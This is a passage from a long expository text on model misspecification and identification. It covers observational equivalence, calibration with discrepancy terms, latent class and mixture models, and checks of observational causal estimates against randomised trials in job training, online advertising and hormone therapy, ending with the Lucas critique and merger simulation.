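Two economic theories can fit the same history and give a central bank opposite advice. Let y be output and m the money supply, both measured as deviations from trend. The bank tightens after output has been high, according to the rule m_t = −0.3y_{t−1} + e_t, where e_t is unpredictable. Output follows

y_t = m_t + 0.8y_{t−1} + u_t

where u_t is random noise. Now let s_t = m_t + 0.3y_{t−1}, which is the part of the money supply that nobody could have predicted. The same equation becomes

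y_t = s_t + 0.5y_{t−1} + u_t

In the first version, all changes in the money supply affect output, while in the second only unexpected changes do. Under the bank's existing rule, the two equations make identical errors in every period, so no amount of data can distinguish between them.

Suppose the bank now wants to stabilise output. If the first equation stays true when the rule changes, the bank can adopt m_t = −0.8y_{t−1}, which cancels the effect of past output and leaves only u_t. If the second equation stays true, people will anticipate the new policy, so s_t will be zero and output will follow y_t = 0.5y_{t−1} + u_t under this or any other predictable rule.

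Sargent's *The Observational Equivalence of Natural and Unnatural Rate Theories of Macroeconomics* (1975) proved this equivalence in a much more general form. His *Testing for Neutrality and Rationality* explains that economists can distinguish the theories only with data from more than one policy regime. Salih Neftci and Sargent tried this with American data and found a change of regime in 1965. They then tested whether each equation stayed the same across the change. At the usual 5% threshold, they rejected this for the equation with all changes in money (p = 0.002) and narrowly failed to reject it for the equation with only surprise changes (p = 0.062). Sargent described the evidence as "fragmentary and unspectacular".

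The same ambiguity affects causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to their effects. Suppose that poor sleep causes stress and stress causes headaches. Poor sleep and headaches will be correlated overall, but not among people with the same level of stress. The same correlations appear if stress causes both poor sleep and headaches. If the relationships are linear and the noise is normal, both graphs can fit the same data perfectly, but helping people sleep would prevent headaches only if the first graph is correct.

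In 1990 the computer scientists Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl showed that two graphs without hidden variables imply the same conditional independences exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and contain the same colliders. A collider occurs where two variables that are not directly connected both cause a third. Colliders leave a distinctive pattern in the data. For example, if poor sleep and bright light both cause headaches but are otherwise unrelated, they will generally be correlated among people with headaches. Observational data can therefore settle the direction of some arrows but not others. Similar theorems apply to the hidden variables that neural networks learn.

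### Is the data at fault, or the model?

Misspecification contributed to the health department's figure of 75 missing people, although some people blame only the data in examples like this. The department wouldn't have needed a model if it had tested everyone in town, but the two lists it had were consistent with other numbers. It got 75 by assuming that everyone had the same chance of being listed.

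Andrews and colleagues define a model's identified set as all the values of the estimand that the model permits, given the distribution of the observables. Suppose the department assumes only that each person is as likely to be on one list as on the other, and that being on one doesn't affect the chance of being on the other. These assumptions are true, but they leave the number of cases unidentified. The identified set starts at 735 and has no upper limit, because any number of people might have no chance of being listed. More cases from the same two lists will never narrow it much. A third list raises the lower end to 820. A random survey of the town would narrow the range much more. If it found 100 cases, about 66 would be on at least one of the two original lists, which suggests a total of around 1,000, with a 95% interval from roughly 880 to 1,160.

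Assuming equal chances for everyone shrinks the identified set to a single number, 735, which is wrong. The model is substantively misspecified, and more cases from the two lists will only make the department more confident in the wrong number. A third list or a survey can show that the assumption is false. For example, the equal-chance model implies that about 90 of the 100 surveyed cases should be on a list. Rejecting the assumption only returns the department to the original identified set, and it then needs the survey to get an estimate because the third list can't provide one.

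In another hypothetical town, 735 people have the disease and each of them really does have a 68% chance of being on each list. The two lists have the same expected counts as before, so the department can't tell from them which town it is in. It uses the same model, but here its estimate is correct, and more listed cases bring it closer to the true number. A third list would be consistent with the model, though it couldn't rule out a group of people who never get listed. A survey could show that a large group of that kind is very unlikely.

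Better data would help in the first town, but so would dropping the false assumption, which would at least have shown the department that it didn't know the answer. With unemployment, data on a second spell for each person could be more useful than data on a million more single spells. If the two types of people in that example had the same chances in both spells, 43% of those who found work in the first month of one spell would do so again in the next, compared with only 12% of those who had taken more than five months. If everyone were alike and started each spell afresh, the figure would be 30% in both groups. Even with this comparison, we have to assume that a long first spell doesn't itself damage a person's chances in the second.

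### How often this matters

The theorems prove that rival explanations exist, but not that they are often true or that the usual assumptions are often far off. Tsiatis chose the example of two causes of death for its simplicity, with "no effort to approach any real mechanism of interaction" between diseases. One of Link's examples uses a wavy distribution of capture probabilities that predicts exactly the same data as a flat one in studies with up to nine attempts. After nine attempts, the flat distribution implies 11 missed animals for every 100 caught, and the wavy one implies 19. Link expected some readers to say that they would never consider fitting such a curve, and replied "That's exactly my point!", because they would never find out if the curve were true. The example is a good reason not to treat fit as proof, but it isn't evidence that real animals behave that way.

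Some quantities may also be estimated more reliably than others. Link reports early signs that unequal capture rates distort estimates of survival less than estimates of population size. In the Slovenian vote, the standard assumption about missing answers gave an estimate within one percentage point of the result. Neither a single vote nor a theorem can show how often that happens. Measuring it requires many cases in which the hidden answer is known.

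## Simulations in which the hidden truth is known

In a simulation, researchers choose the hidden answer themselves, so they can measure exactly how far a wrong model's answer is from it.

### A machine with friction

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, studied an imaginary machine that turns effort x into work. Without losses it would produce 0.65 units of work per unit of effort, and this efficiency is the hidden quantity. Friction takes a growing share as the effort rises, so the true output is

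0.65x/(1 + 0.05x)

The fitted model leaves friction out and treats output as βx plus noise, where β is the efficiency. O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives the estimates of β for different amounts of data and ranges of effort, with posterior standard deviations in brackets:

| Observations | Effort from 0.1 to 2 | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
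| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 | 0.565 | 0.529 |

In the middle column, the estimate from 11 observations is three standard deviations from the true efficiency, and the estimate from 91 observations is more than six away. The one good estimate, 0.656, is accurate by luck, since it falls towards 0.605 when more data from the same range are added.

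An analyst would have little reason to suspect that the line is wrong. Between efforts of 0.1 and 4, a line with slope 0.565 stays within about 0.1 of the true curve, while the spreads in the table imply measurement noise of about 0.25. O'Hagan remarks that it takes a lot of data to see any curvature. But at an effort of 6, the line predicts an output of 3.4 when the true output is 3.0.

Data from a wider range can improve one estimate and make another worse. In O'Hagan's second example, an object heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium does, and the fitted model has the wrong formula for the cooling. With 91 observations up to time 1, the model's estimate of the peak temperature is 19.4, but the true value is 12.2. With observations up to time 4, which include the peak, this estimate improves to 11.9, but the estimated initial heating rate moves from 10.6 to 12.8, further from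 the true rate of 10.

The remedy is to add a discrepancy term, an unknown function δ(x) that stands for whatever the model leaves out:

output = βx + δ(x) + noise

Marc Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed this in 2001. They gave δ a Gaussian process prior, a probability distribution over smooth curves, centred on zero. For the machine, this made predictions accurate within the range of the data, and more data improved them. The posterior for β became much wider and stopped getting worse as data accumulated, but it still missed 0.65.

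β is no longer identified, because for any value of β, setting δ to the true curve minus βx reproduces the curve exactly. Unlimited data would determine the sum of βx and δ, but only the prior can determine how much of it comes from each.

O'Hagan therefore built knowledge about friction into the prior. Friction causes no loss at zero effort and a greater loss as effort rises, so the new prior required δ and its slope to be zero at x = 0, and δ to be falling at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5. The slope of the true curve at zero is β plus the slope of δ there. Because the prior sets the slope of δ to zero at that point, β must equal the slope of the true curve, which is 0.65. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan report that they recovered the true value only with realistic priors of this kind.

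Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, show how much the answer can depend on such an assumption. They simulate a ball falling through air for one second, with gravity set to 10, and fit a model that ignores air resistance, which gives a best-fitting gravity of 7.41. Here the misfit is easy to see, because the model is wrong by up to about 0.2 metres and the measurements are accurate to about 0.01, but seeing it doesn't reveal the true gravity. Assuming that the discrepancy averages zero over the whole fall gives 7.76. Assuming that it averages zero over the first half, when the ball is slower and air resistance matters less, gives 8.94. Assuming an average of 0.374 metres over the whole fall gives exactly 10, but Li and Xiong could calculate that figure only because they had chosen the true gravity.

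Engineers now use discrepancy terms widely. The review *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) says that they help prevent biased parameter estimates and that carefully chosen priors are essential. In the machine and ball examples, the discrepancy term removed the bias only when the prior correctly described the missing physics.

### Diagnostic tests that share their mistakes

Doctors may have several imperfect tests for a disease but no gold standard (a test accurate enough to treat as the truth). They can still estimate how accurate the tests are with a latent class model, which treats whether a person has the disease as the latent variable. The simplest version assumes conditional independence, which means that among people with the disease, and among people without it, a mistake on one test doesn't make a mistake on another more likely. *Insights into latent class analysis of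 diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives formulas for three tests that show how the model turns agreement between tests into estimates of their accuracy. The formulas "clearly have no basis" if the tests tend to be wrong about the same people.

Suppose that 200 people out of 1,000 have a disease. Half of the 200 have a severe form, which each of three tests detects with probability 0.9, and half have a mild form, which each test detects with probability 0.5. Each test also gives a false positive for 10% of healthy people. On average, 596 people will be positive on no test, 235 on one, 83 on two and 86 on all three. A model with independent mistakes can match all four numbers exactly:

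| | Truth | Independent mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Share with the disease | 20% | 15% |
| Share of cases that each test detects | 70% | 82% |
| False positives among healthy people | 10% | 11% |

The model overestimates the tests' accuracy because a mild case with one positive result looks like a healthy person with a false alarm. As with the two lists of disease cases, testing more people won't help, but a fourth test of the same kind would let researchers check the assumption of independence. Even then, a standard check with 1,000 people would miss the problem about six times in ten.

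Erosheva and Joutard, in *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard*, describe two main kinds of statistical model that allow for shared mistakes. One gives each person a normally distributed random effect that influences all of their results, and the other divides people into a few groups. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that the estimated accuracy of the tests depends on which form of dependence the analyst assumes. In general, it is nearly impossible to tell from the test results which form is right.

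In a follow-up paper, Albert and Dodd assumed that a fraction of people also get the gold-standard test. According to a summary from the National Institutes of Health, giving that test to even a small percentage of people made the estimates insensitive to the assumed dependence. Those people's disease status is observed, so a model that is wrong about it fits the data worse.

### More data, more clusters

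Biologists often want to know how many types of cell a tissue contains. They commonly use a mixture model, which treats the data as coming from several clusters, each with a distribution of a standard shape such as the normal. The Bayesian version puts a prior on the number of clusters. If the assumed shape is exactly right, the posterior concentrates on the true number as data accumulate.

*Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (Cai, Campbell and Broderick, 2020) proves that if the assumed cluster shape is even slightly wrong, the posterior probability of any particular number of clusters goes to zero as the data grow. The theorem applies when no finite mixture of the assumed shapes equals the true distribution but such mixtures can come as close to it as desired. It also requires some technical conditions, which normal distributions satisfy.

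The proof first shows that, with enough data, the posterior puts almost all its probability on mixtures very close to the true distribution. It then shows that there is a limit to how close a mixture with a fixed number of clusters can get. The posterior probability of any fixed number of clusters therefore falls toward zero as data accumulate. The model improves its predictions by adding clusters, which makes its count of them less accurate.

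A single cluster with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal, shows why the problem can stay hidden in small samples. The KL divergence of the best-fitting normal is about 0.072, so with 50 observations its log-likelihood is about 3.6 below that of the true distribution. Adding a second normal component adds three parameters. BIC, a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters, improves only if they raise the log-likelihood by more than 5.9. With 1,000 observations the gap is about 72 and the threshold is only 10, so BIC favours the second component even though there is only one cluster.

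Cai and colleagues ran simulations with 50 to 10,000 observations from one or two clusters. The posterior settled around the correct number of clusters when they were normal, but when they were Laplace, it kept moving to higher numbers as the sample grew. It also kept moving up when only 1% of the data came from a Laplace distribution. Those points lay away from the two normal clusters, so three clusters would have been a fair description, but the posterior didn't settle on three. Capping the number of clusters doesn't solve this, because the posterior then typically concentrates on the cap.

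They also tried real gene-activity data from 3,008 mouse brain cells, for which they had a reference number of cell types. The model's estimate matched that number with 100 cells, but rose as they added more. They used a deliberately simple model, but their theorem implies that a more elaborate one would have the same problem unless its cluster shapes were exactly right. They acknowledge that the count may still be useful in a finite sample if the analyst accounts for the sample size.

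Results were better in two simulations where the model's clusters had the right form. In *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (2026), survey answers came from two hidden classes of people, and BIC on average favoured two classes over one or three. The three-class model sorted people about as well as the correct one, so the extra class did little harm if the only goal was sorting. *A latent space hidden Markov model for clustering views* (2026) simulated a network that switches between three hidden regimes. A criterion similar to BIC rejected two regimes in almost every dataset, but barely distinguished between three, four and five, because the model left the extra regimes empty. When the model used two dimensions for the network's hidden space instead of the correct three, it still recovered the regimes exactly, and only the intervals for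 positions in that space were worse.

### Causal effects with too few hidden groups

Using too few clusters can do more harm when estimating a causal effect. *Causal mediation analysis for longitudinal and survival data in continuous time* (2025) simulated patients with high blood pressure, using estimates from an American heart study to make them realistic. In one scenario, the patients came from ten hidden clusters with different risks, but the fitted model allowed for only two. The goal was to estimate how medication affected the chance of surviving to a given age, apart from any effect through blood pressure. In the simulated population, the true effect was to lower the chance of surviving to 65 by 16 percentage points.

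The model's 95% intervals contained the true effect 33% of the time with 1,500 patients and 28% of the time with 2,500. When the patients really came from two classes, the intervals contained it 99% of the time. The study measured errors in the effects but not how well the two-class model fitted the records.

The paper attributes the poor coverage to convergence on a pseudo-true value, but judging by its figures, this seems to be only part of the reason. The error averaged across datasets fell from 4.8 percentage points to 1.9 as the sample grew, while the typical error in a single dataset fell only from about 10 points to 9. The intervals were 6 or 7 points wide, too narrow even for the scatter of the estimates around their own average. A more flexible model, in which the number of classes was estimated from the data, had typical errors of about 4 points, and its intervals contained the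 truth about 80% of the time.

A wrong model of the hidden variables can still be much better than none. *Correcting Bartlett factor-score error for latent covariates* (2026) estimates the effect of a treatment after adjusting for hidden traits, each measured through several imperfect indicators. Ignoring the measurement error gave a bias of about 0.12, whatever the sample size. A correction that assumed independent errors, when some pairs of errors had a correlation of 0.30, reduced the bias to 0.037 with 1,000 people and 0.027 with 5,000. With the correct assumption, the biases were 0.023 and 0.009, so the false assumption added 0.014 in the smaller sample and 0.018 in the larger one. More data didn't remove this added bias, but it was small compared with the bias that the correction removed.

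### From simulated errors to real ones

O'Hagan calls the problem of the simple machine "completely general", because all models are wrong and the mistakes are harder to see in complicated ones. The mechanism may be general, but the size of the error depends on the truth that the researcher chose, and a simulation doesn't show how much friction a real machine has. If friction in the simulated machine were a tenth as strong, the estimate from efforts between 0.1 and 4 would converge to 0.64 instead of 0.565, and the error would be too small to matter to most engineers.

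Basing a simulation on real records only partly helps. The blood-pressure study tested its flexible model on simulated patients, then applied it to 2,552 real ones. The model estimated that medication lowered the chance of survival, by about 13 percentage points at ages 50 to 55. The study warns against reading this as evidence of harm, because the treated patients were probably at higher risk in ways that the records don't capture, as in the hospital example. Its simulations varied the shape of the relationships and the number of hidden classes, but we can't learn from either how much sicker the treated patients were.

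## Causal estimates checked against randomised experiments

A randomised trial can show how far a causal estimate from ordinary records is from the truth. In the usual design, researchers take a trial and set aside its control group. In its place they put people who went untreated for other reasons, and then estimate the effect with the methods they would have used without a trial. The gap between the two results has several sources:

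estimate − trial result = bias + sampling error in both + any difference between the effects they measure

Only the bias counts against the model. The other terms can make a method look better or worse than it is.

### A job programme without its control group

In the mid-1970s, the National Supported Work programme gave temporary jobs to Americans who had great trouble finding work, including women on welfare, former offenders and school dropouts. It chose participants at random from qualified applicants, so comparing their later earnings with those of the applicants not chosen measured its effect. *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (LaLonde, 1986) put the gain at $851 a year for women and $886 for men, in 1982 dollars.

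LaLonde then replaced the control group with people from two national surveys, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and the Current Population Survey (CPS). These are some of the estimates for men:

| Method | Real controls | PSID men | CPS men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain difference in 1978 earnings | $886 | −$15,578 | −$8,870 |
| Adjusted for age, schooling and race | $798 | −$8,067 | −$4,416 |
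| Difference in earnings growth since 1975 | $847 | $425 | $1,714 |
| Adjusted for 1975 earnings and all other recorded variables | $662 | −$1,228 | −$805 |

With the real controls, the choice of method hardly matters, because random assignment had already made the groups alike. The men in the surveys were very different from the trainees. In 1975 they earned an average of about $19,000 in the PSID and $14,000 in the CPS, while the trainees earned $3,000. When the survey men are used as the comparison group, the programme appears to have lowered earnings, even after adjustment for every recorded variable.

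The comparison of earnings growth came closest to the experimental estimate, but LaLonde doubted that an econometrician would have reported it. The trainees' earnings had fallen shortly before they joined the programme and would probably have recovered somewhat without any help.

LaLonde also tried smaller comparison groups of more similar people, such as men who were out of work in 1976. After he adjusted for earlier earnings and other characteristics, the estimates still varied widely, from −$1,228 to $1,466 for men and from −$99 to $2,919 for women. A method that also modelled the decision to join the programme usually came closer to the trial result, but its estimates for men ranged from −$1,333 to $213.

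Chance could explain some of the smaller misses, but not the larger ones. The men's benchmark has a standard error of $476, so its 95% interval runs from about −$50 to $1,800.

An analyst without a trial could have tested each model on earnings in 1975. The training hadn't started by then, so a sound model should find no effect. This test rejected many bad estimates, but it would also have rejected one only $19 from the women's benchmark, and it passed one about $2,100 too high.

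The estimate that wrongly passed used 118 women from the PSID who had been on welfare and out of work. They were about seven years older than the experiment's controls but otherwise similar in the records, and in 1975 they earned $937 on average, compared with $877 for the controls. By 1979 the controls were earning $3,819 and the PSID women $1,602. Women who apply to a job programme may be more ready to work than women who don't, but the 1975 records didn't show this difference.

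### Why modern methods agree with one another

In 1999, the economists Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba got more encouraging results from the same programme. They kept only the men whose 1974 earnings were also on record, for whom the trial gave an effect of $1,794. They then estimated each man's propensity score, the probability of being in the programme given his recorded characteristics, and compared trainees with survey men who had similar scores. Their estimates were close to this benchmark. But Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd found that similar methods missed the benchmark for LaLonde's original, larger group of men.

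Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, revisited the dispute with a range of modern estimators, including machine-learning ones. They first removed trainees who had no counterpart in the survey, and survey men who resembled no trainee. After this trimming, the methods largely agreed with one another. With CPS men, the estimates clustered around the trial's figure for the trimmed sample, $1,911. With PSID men they were also similar to each other, but all of them were negative, when the trial gave $306. (The trimmed samples were small, so chance could account for that gap.)

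The methods agree because they all estimate the same quantity:

average earnings of trainees − average earnings of non-trainees with the same recorded characteristics

If every trainee has comparable non-trainees, the data determine this number. LaLonde's methods had to extrapolate from men earning $19,000 to men earning $3,000, and they disagreed largely because each extrapolated differently. Trimming removes most of the extrapolation and most of the disagreement. But the number equals the effect of the programme only if there is no unmeasured confounding, which none of the methods can test. If there is a hidden difference between the groups, all the estimates will have the same error, just as any sound way of fitting the line in the hospital example would have given a slope of −1.

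Imbens and Xu therefore ran a placebo test, which estimates an effect that is known to be zero. Like LaLonde, they used earnings in 1975 as the outcome, but they could now adjust for earnings in 1974. With the real controls, the estimates were close to zero. With men from either survey, every method gave a large negative estimate.

The CPS comparison failed the placebo test even though its main estimate was about right. This can happen because the main analysis adjusts for 1975 earnings and the placebo test can't. But without the trial, an analyst would have had little reason to trust the CPS estimate over the PSID one. Imbens and Xu describe the combination of Dehejia and Wahba's subsample with CPS men as an outlier in how well it recovers the benchmark.

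Even there, the average was correct, but the estimates for particular kinds of men had large errors. In the untrimmed CPS data, the estimated effect ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102 depending on the men's characteristics, compared with −$236 to $3,817 with the experimental controls.

Imbens and Xu conclude that modern methods can be highly credible when placebo tests support them. Their example is a survey of lottery players that includes six years of earnings from before they won, and it passes these tests easily. Six years of earnings allow a much stronger test than the single year LaLonde had, but a comparison group can pass and still give a wrong estimate, as LaLonde's group of 118 women did.

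### Thousands of variables and billions of records

LaLonde had a few hundred trainees of each sex and only a handful of facts about each person. Facebook has far more data and also runs experiments. When an advertiser wants to evaluate a campaign, Facebook randomly assigns some users to a control group that never sees the ads. Only some of the other users see the ads, depending on how often they visit and whether the advertiser wins the automatic auction for space on their screen.

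An advertiser without a control group can only compare users who saw the ads with users who didn't. These groups would differ even if the ads had no effect, because active users see more ads and buy more online, and because the auction is more likely to show ads to people whom Facebook expects to respond.

*A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) tried to correct for this in 15 campaigns. It measured lift, the percentage by which the ads raised the share of people who bought something or took another desired action. For one retailer, the experiment gave a lift of 73%. The raw comparison gave 316%, and matching people by age and gender gave 222%. One method that used all the recorded variables gave 74%.

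The methods did not do as well in another campaign, where the experiment gave a lift of 2.4% and the closest non-experimental estimate was 1,306%. In half of the studies, all the methods were off by a factor of three.

The standard check on matching did not reveal the error. Analysts look at whether the matched groups have similar recorded characteristics, and in every campaign the groups did. Gordon and colleagues also calculated how informative a missing variable would have to be to remove the error. In some campaigns, it would have to explain more than all the recorded variables together.

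A larger study tested whether better data and more flexible models would help. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, analysed 663 Facebook experiments, with more than 5,000 variables about each user. These included Facebook's own prediction of how likely the user was to respond to the ad. Deep neural networks estimated who would see the ads and who would buy. The researchers fed the results into propensity-score matching and into double machine learning, a doubly robust method that uses both models. The median lifts were:

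| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Suppose an advertiser believes that ads lifted purchases by 24% when the true lift was 5%. For the same total sales, the advertiser will credit the ads with about four times as many extra purchases as they produced. Both methods still beat the raw comparison in roughly four cases out of five.

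This study also gives the most direct evidence on whether good prediction is a sign of a good causal estimate. The researchers tested each model of who would buy on people whose data had not been used to fit it. They scored the model by the chance that it ranked a randomly chosen buyer above a randomly chosen non-buyer, so guessing would score 50%. The median score was 79%, and the best scores were around 98%.

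The researchers were surprised that the causal error didn't fall steadily as this score rose. The score gave some information about the error when combined with other features of a campaign, but a high score didn't guarantee a small error. Better models of who would see the ads were associated with smaller errors for matching, but not for double machine learning.

Gordon and colleagues think the error comes more from the data than from the models. Who sees an ad depends on the details of each auction, which platforms don't usually keep. The 5,000 variables describe the users well but leave out much of the process that determined which of them saw the ads. Gordon and colleagues point to a 2021 study by Tunuguntla, who had records of individual bids and came close to the experimental result. One success is limited evidence, but it fits their explanation.

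### Hormone therapy and the first year

The best-known mismatch in medicine concerns hormone therapy after the menopause. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 summary of observational studies in which women who took combined oestrogen and progestin had about two-thirds the risk of coronary heart disease of women who didn't. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a trial of more than 16,000 women, reported a hazard ratio of 1.29 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.63), meaning that the rate of heart disease was 29% higher with the therapy than with a placebo.

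Much of the gap between the observational and randomised results on hormone therapy seems to have come from when the observational studies began following women, though women who choose the therapy may also be healthier in other ways. According to *Point: Incident Exposures, Prevalent Exposures, and Causal Inference*, these studies started with women who were already taking hormones, most of whom had passed the early period in which the risk is highest.

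In HERS, an earlier trial in women who already had heart disease, the hazard ratio for hormone therapy changed with time since the start of treatment. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* reports it as 1.52 in the first year, 0.67 in the fourth and fifth years, and 0.99 overall. A study that enrolled only women who had already taken the therapy for three years could therefore have found a large benefit.

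Even the low figure for later years might not reflect a benefit. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 women are prone to heart attacks, and that in the first year 40 of them have one with the therapy and 20 without it. After that, the therapy does nothing, and a quarter of the remaining prone women have a heart attack in the second year. That makes 15 among the 960 treated women who have not yet had one, and 20 among the 980 untreated. A study that began in the second year would find the risk 23% lower with the therapy, although its only effect was to cause heart attacks in the first year.

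In 2008, the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the Nurses' Health Study as if it were a trial. It was one of the observational studies that had suggested a benefit from hormone therapy. The researchers compared women who started therapy with women who did not, and followed both groups from that moment. They traced much of the gap between the observational and randomised results to the question the earlier analyses were designed to answer. *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* similarly describes the earlier studies as comparing time on hormones with time off them, which didn't correspond to any proper trial.

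The Women's Health Initiative also followed women outside its trial. When researchers grouped these women by how long they had been taking hormones, the results for heart disease were consistent with the trial's.

Part of the original disagreement may have come from real differences between the women. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy* found that women in the trials were older and had more underlying disease, and that the effects varied with when women started therapy.

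Checking predictive accuracy would not have exposed the mistake. A woman who has taken hormones for five years without a heart attack may well have a lower risk than average next year, and a model fitted to women like her can predict that correctly. But a woman deciding whether to start needs to know about the first year, which the studies had largely missed.

### Imitating trials with medical records

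Epidemiologists now try to avoid such mistakes through target trial emulation. They first describe the trial they would like to run, including who could join, which treatments it would compare and when follow-up would begin. Then they apply that plan to existing records. The start of follow-up matters because a patient who begins a drug six months into a study must have survived those six months, and counting those months as time on the drug makes the drug look protective.

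A Swedish study imitated IDEAL, a trial of when to start dialysis. Like the trial, it found death rates with early and late dialysis within about 4% of each other, but traditional analyses, which had biases related to timing and survival, reversed the result. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites this case in a review of 106 comparisons between trials and their imitations.

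The RCT-DUPLICATE project, which published its results in 2023, used American insurance claims to imitate 32 drug trials. The correlation between the original and imitated results was 0.82. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the researchers could imitate most closely with the claims data, although they made that division after the fact. They had also chosen trials that looked feasible to imitate. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results* explains that, for a trial to qualify, the claims had to record such things as its main outcome, treatments and eligibility criteria.

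In the wider review by Wang, Tang and colleagues, the correlation was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 closest imitations. On average, the imitations did not clearly overstate or understate effects. In 84 of the 106 pairs, the two results differed by no more than sampling error would normally allow, compared with about 101 expected if sampling error were the only source of disagreement. Among the close imitations, 54 of 62 agreed this well, compared with about 59 expected. Imitating a trial closely therefore seems to remove much of the disagreement, but probably not all of it.

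Observational results can be close to trial results on average and still differ widely in individual comparisons. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* drew on 29 earlier reviews of drug research, in which most of the observational studies were not designed to imitate particular trials. The typical observational result was close to the typical trial result, but 43% of the differences between observational and trial results were extreme.

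The features associated with disagreement were mostly matters of study design. In a reanalysis of 29 RCT-DUPLICATE trials, three features explained much of the disagreement: treatments that began in hospital, which the claims didn't show; trials that made patients stop some of their existing medicines; and drugs that took a long time to work. An analyst can check for all three before fitting a model, but accurate predictions of the claims data would not reveal them.

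The effects of drugs may be easier to estimate without randomisation than those of advertising or job programmes. In 71% of the pairs in the 2026 review, the trial compared two active drugs and the imitation used the same or a similar comparison, so both groups were patients whose doctors had decided to treat them. Facebook's system, by contrast, selected people partly on their predicted response.

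The imitations also had an advantage over ordinary studies, because in every pair in the review the trial's result was already public when the researchers did their work. Knowing the result can influence how researchers analyse data, and they may be less likely to publish an imitation that doesn't match it. Researchers had publicly registered their plans for only 17 of the 49 studies.

Studies published before the matching trials have a worse record. In an earlier review of 16 such comparisons, Hemkens and colleagues found that the studies markedly overestimated treatment benefits, with mortality estimates that differed from the trials' by a factor of 1.31 on average. These studies weren't designed to imitate trials, so their poor results could come from weaker methods as well as from not knowing the trials' results.

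### When there is no trial

Most studies that imitate a trial have no real trial to be checked against. In the final stage of screening, Wang, Tang and colleagues excluded 446 studies because they imitated a hypothetical trial, and kept 49 that could be compared with a real one. Ethics, cost or practical difficulty may have prevented a trial, and these obstacles can also make a question different from those that trials have answered. The Facebook evidence is similarly limited because it comes only from advertisers who chose to run an experiment.

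Even when a trial exists, its patients may differ from the people in the data used to imitate it. Two of the imitations used records from American veterans, 98.8% of whom were men, to copy trials in which 66% of the patients were men. Their results differed from the trials' by more than sampling error would normally explain. The imitations' estimates could have been biased, or both sets of results could have been right for their own populations. Which of these is true can't be determined from the comparison alone.

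Researchers sometimes check that their method reproduces a trial's result, then apply it to people whom the trial left out, such as pregnant women or patients with several illnesses. This assumes that the records capture the reasons for treatment as well for these people as for those who resemble the trial's participants. Doctors may prescribe a drug to pregnant women only when their condition is unusually serious. If the records don't show how serious it was, a method that matched the trial can still give a wrong estimate of the drug's effect in pregnant women.

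## Economic models checked against policy changes and mergers

Governments often need to predict the effects of something nobody has tried, such as a merger between two particular companies or a new school subsidy. Economists often use structural models for this, which describe what people and firms want, what they expect, and what they give up with each choice. Economists infer these hidden quantities from past choices, then change a rule or a price in the model and calculate what the same people and firms would do. Sometimes the change later happens, and anyone can compare the forecast with the outcome.

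### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that an equation can forecast well under one policy and fail when the policy changes. The usual example is the Phillips curve, which describes how inflation tends to be high when unemployment is low. In the United States, unemployment fell from 6.7% in 1961 to 3.5% in 1969, while inflation rose from about 1% to 5.5%. It looked as if a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. But in 1975 both were high, with unemployment at 8.5% and inflation at about 9%.

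Suppose that only unexpected inflation affects unemployment:

unemployment = 5 − (inflation − expected inflation)

While inflation varies unpredictably around 2%, people expect 2%, and the data fit the equation unemployment = 7 − inflation. This equation forecasts perfectly under the existing policy. A government that relies on it will think that 4% inflation can hold unemployment at 3%. Unemployment does stay at 3% until people come to expect 4% inflation. It then returns to 5%, and the equation that fits the data becomes unemployment = 9 − inflation.

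Economists responded to Lucas's argument by estimating things that policy doesn't change, such as preferences and technology, and by modeling expectations explicitly. This helps only if the model is right about all of these. Sargent's equivalence result showed that data from a single policy regime may not be enough to tell which theory of expectations is correct.

Economists disagree about how much the Lucas critique matters in practice. Oil prices also jumped in the 1970s, so that decade is not a clean test. In 1995, Neil Ericsson and John Irons searched the papers that cited Lucas and found virtually no evidence that the problem had arisen in real data. But in 2001, Jesper Lindé simulated an economy in which the critique was true and found that a standard test often failed to detect it in samples of realistic size. Glenn Rudebusch argued in 2005 that past changes in American monetary policy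 were probably too small to shift the forecasting equations noticeably. If so, the equations' past stability is weak evidence that they would still hold after a radical change.

### How to simulate a merger

Merger simulation starts with an estimate of demand, meaning how the sales of each product respond to its own price and to the prices of its rivals. Firms rarely publish their costs, so economists infer them by assuming that each firm already charges its most profitable price, given what its rivals charge. For a firm with one product, this implies

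(price − cost)/price = 1/elasticity

where cost is the cost of one more unit, and elasticity is the percentage of sales lost when the price rises by 1%. A firm that charges 10 and faces an elasticity of 2 must have a cost of 5. The last step is to put both firms' products under one owner and solve for the new prices. These are usually higher, because some of the customers who leave one product now switch to another that the same firm owns.

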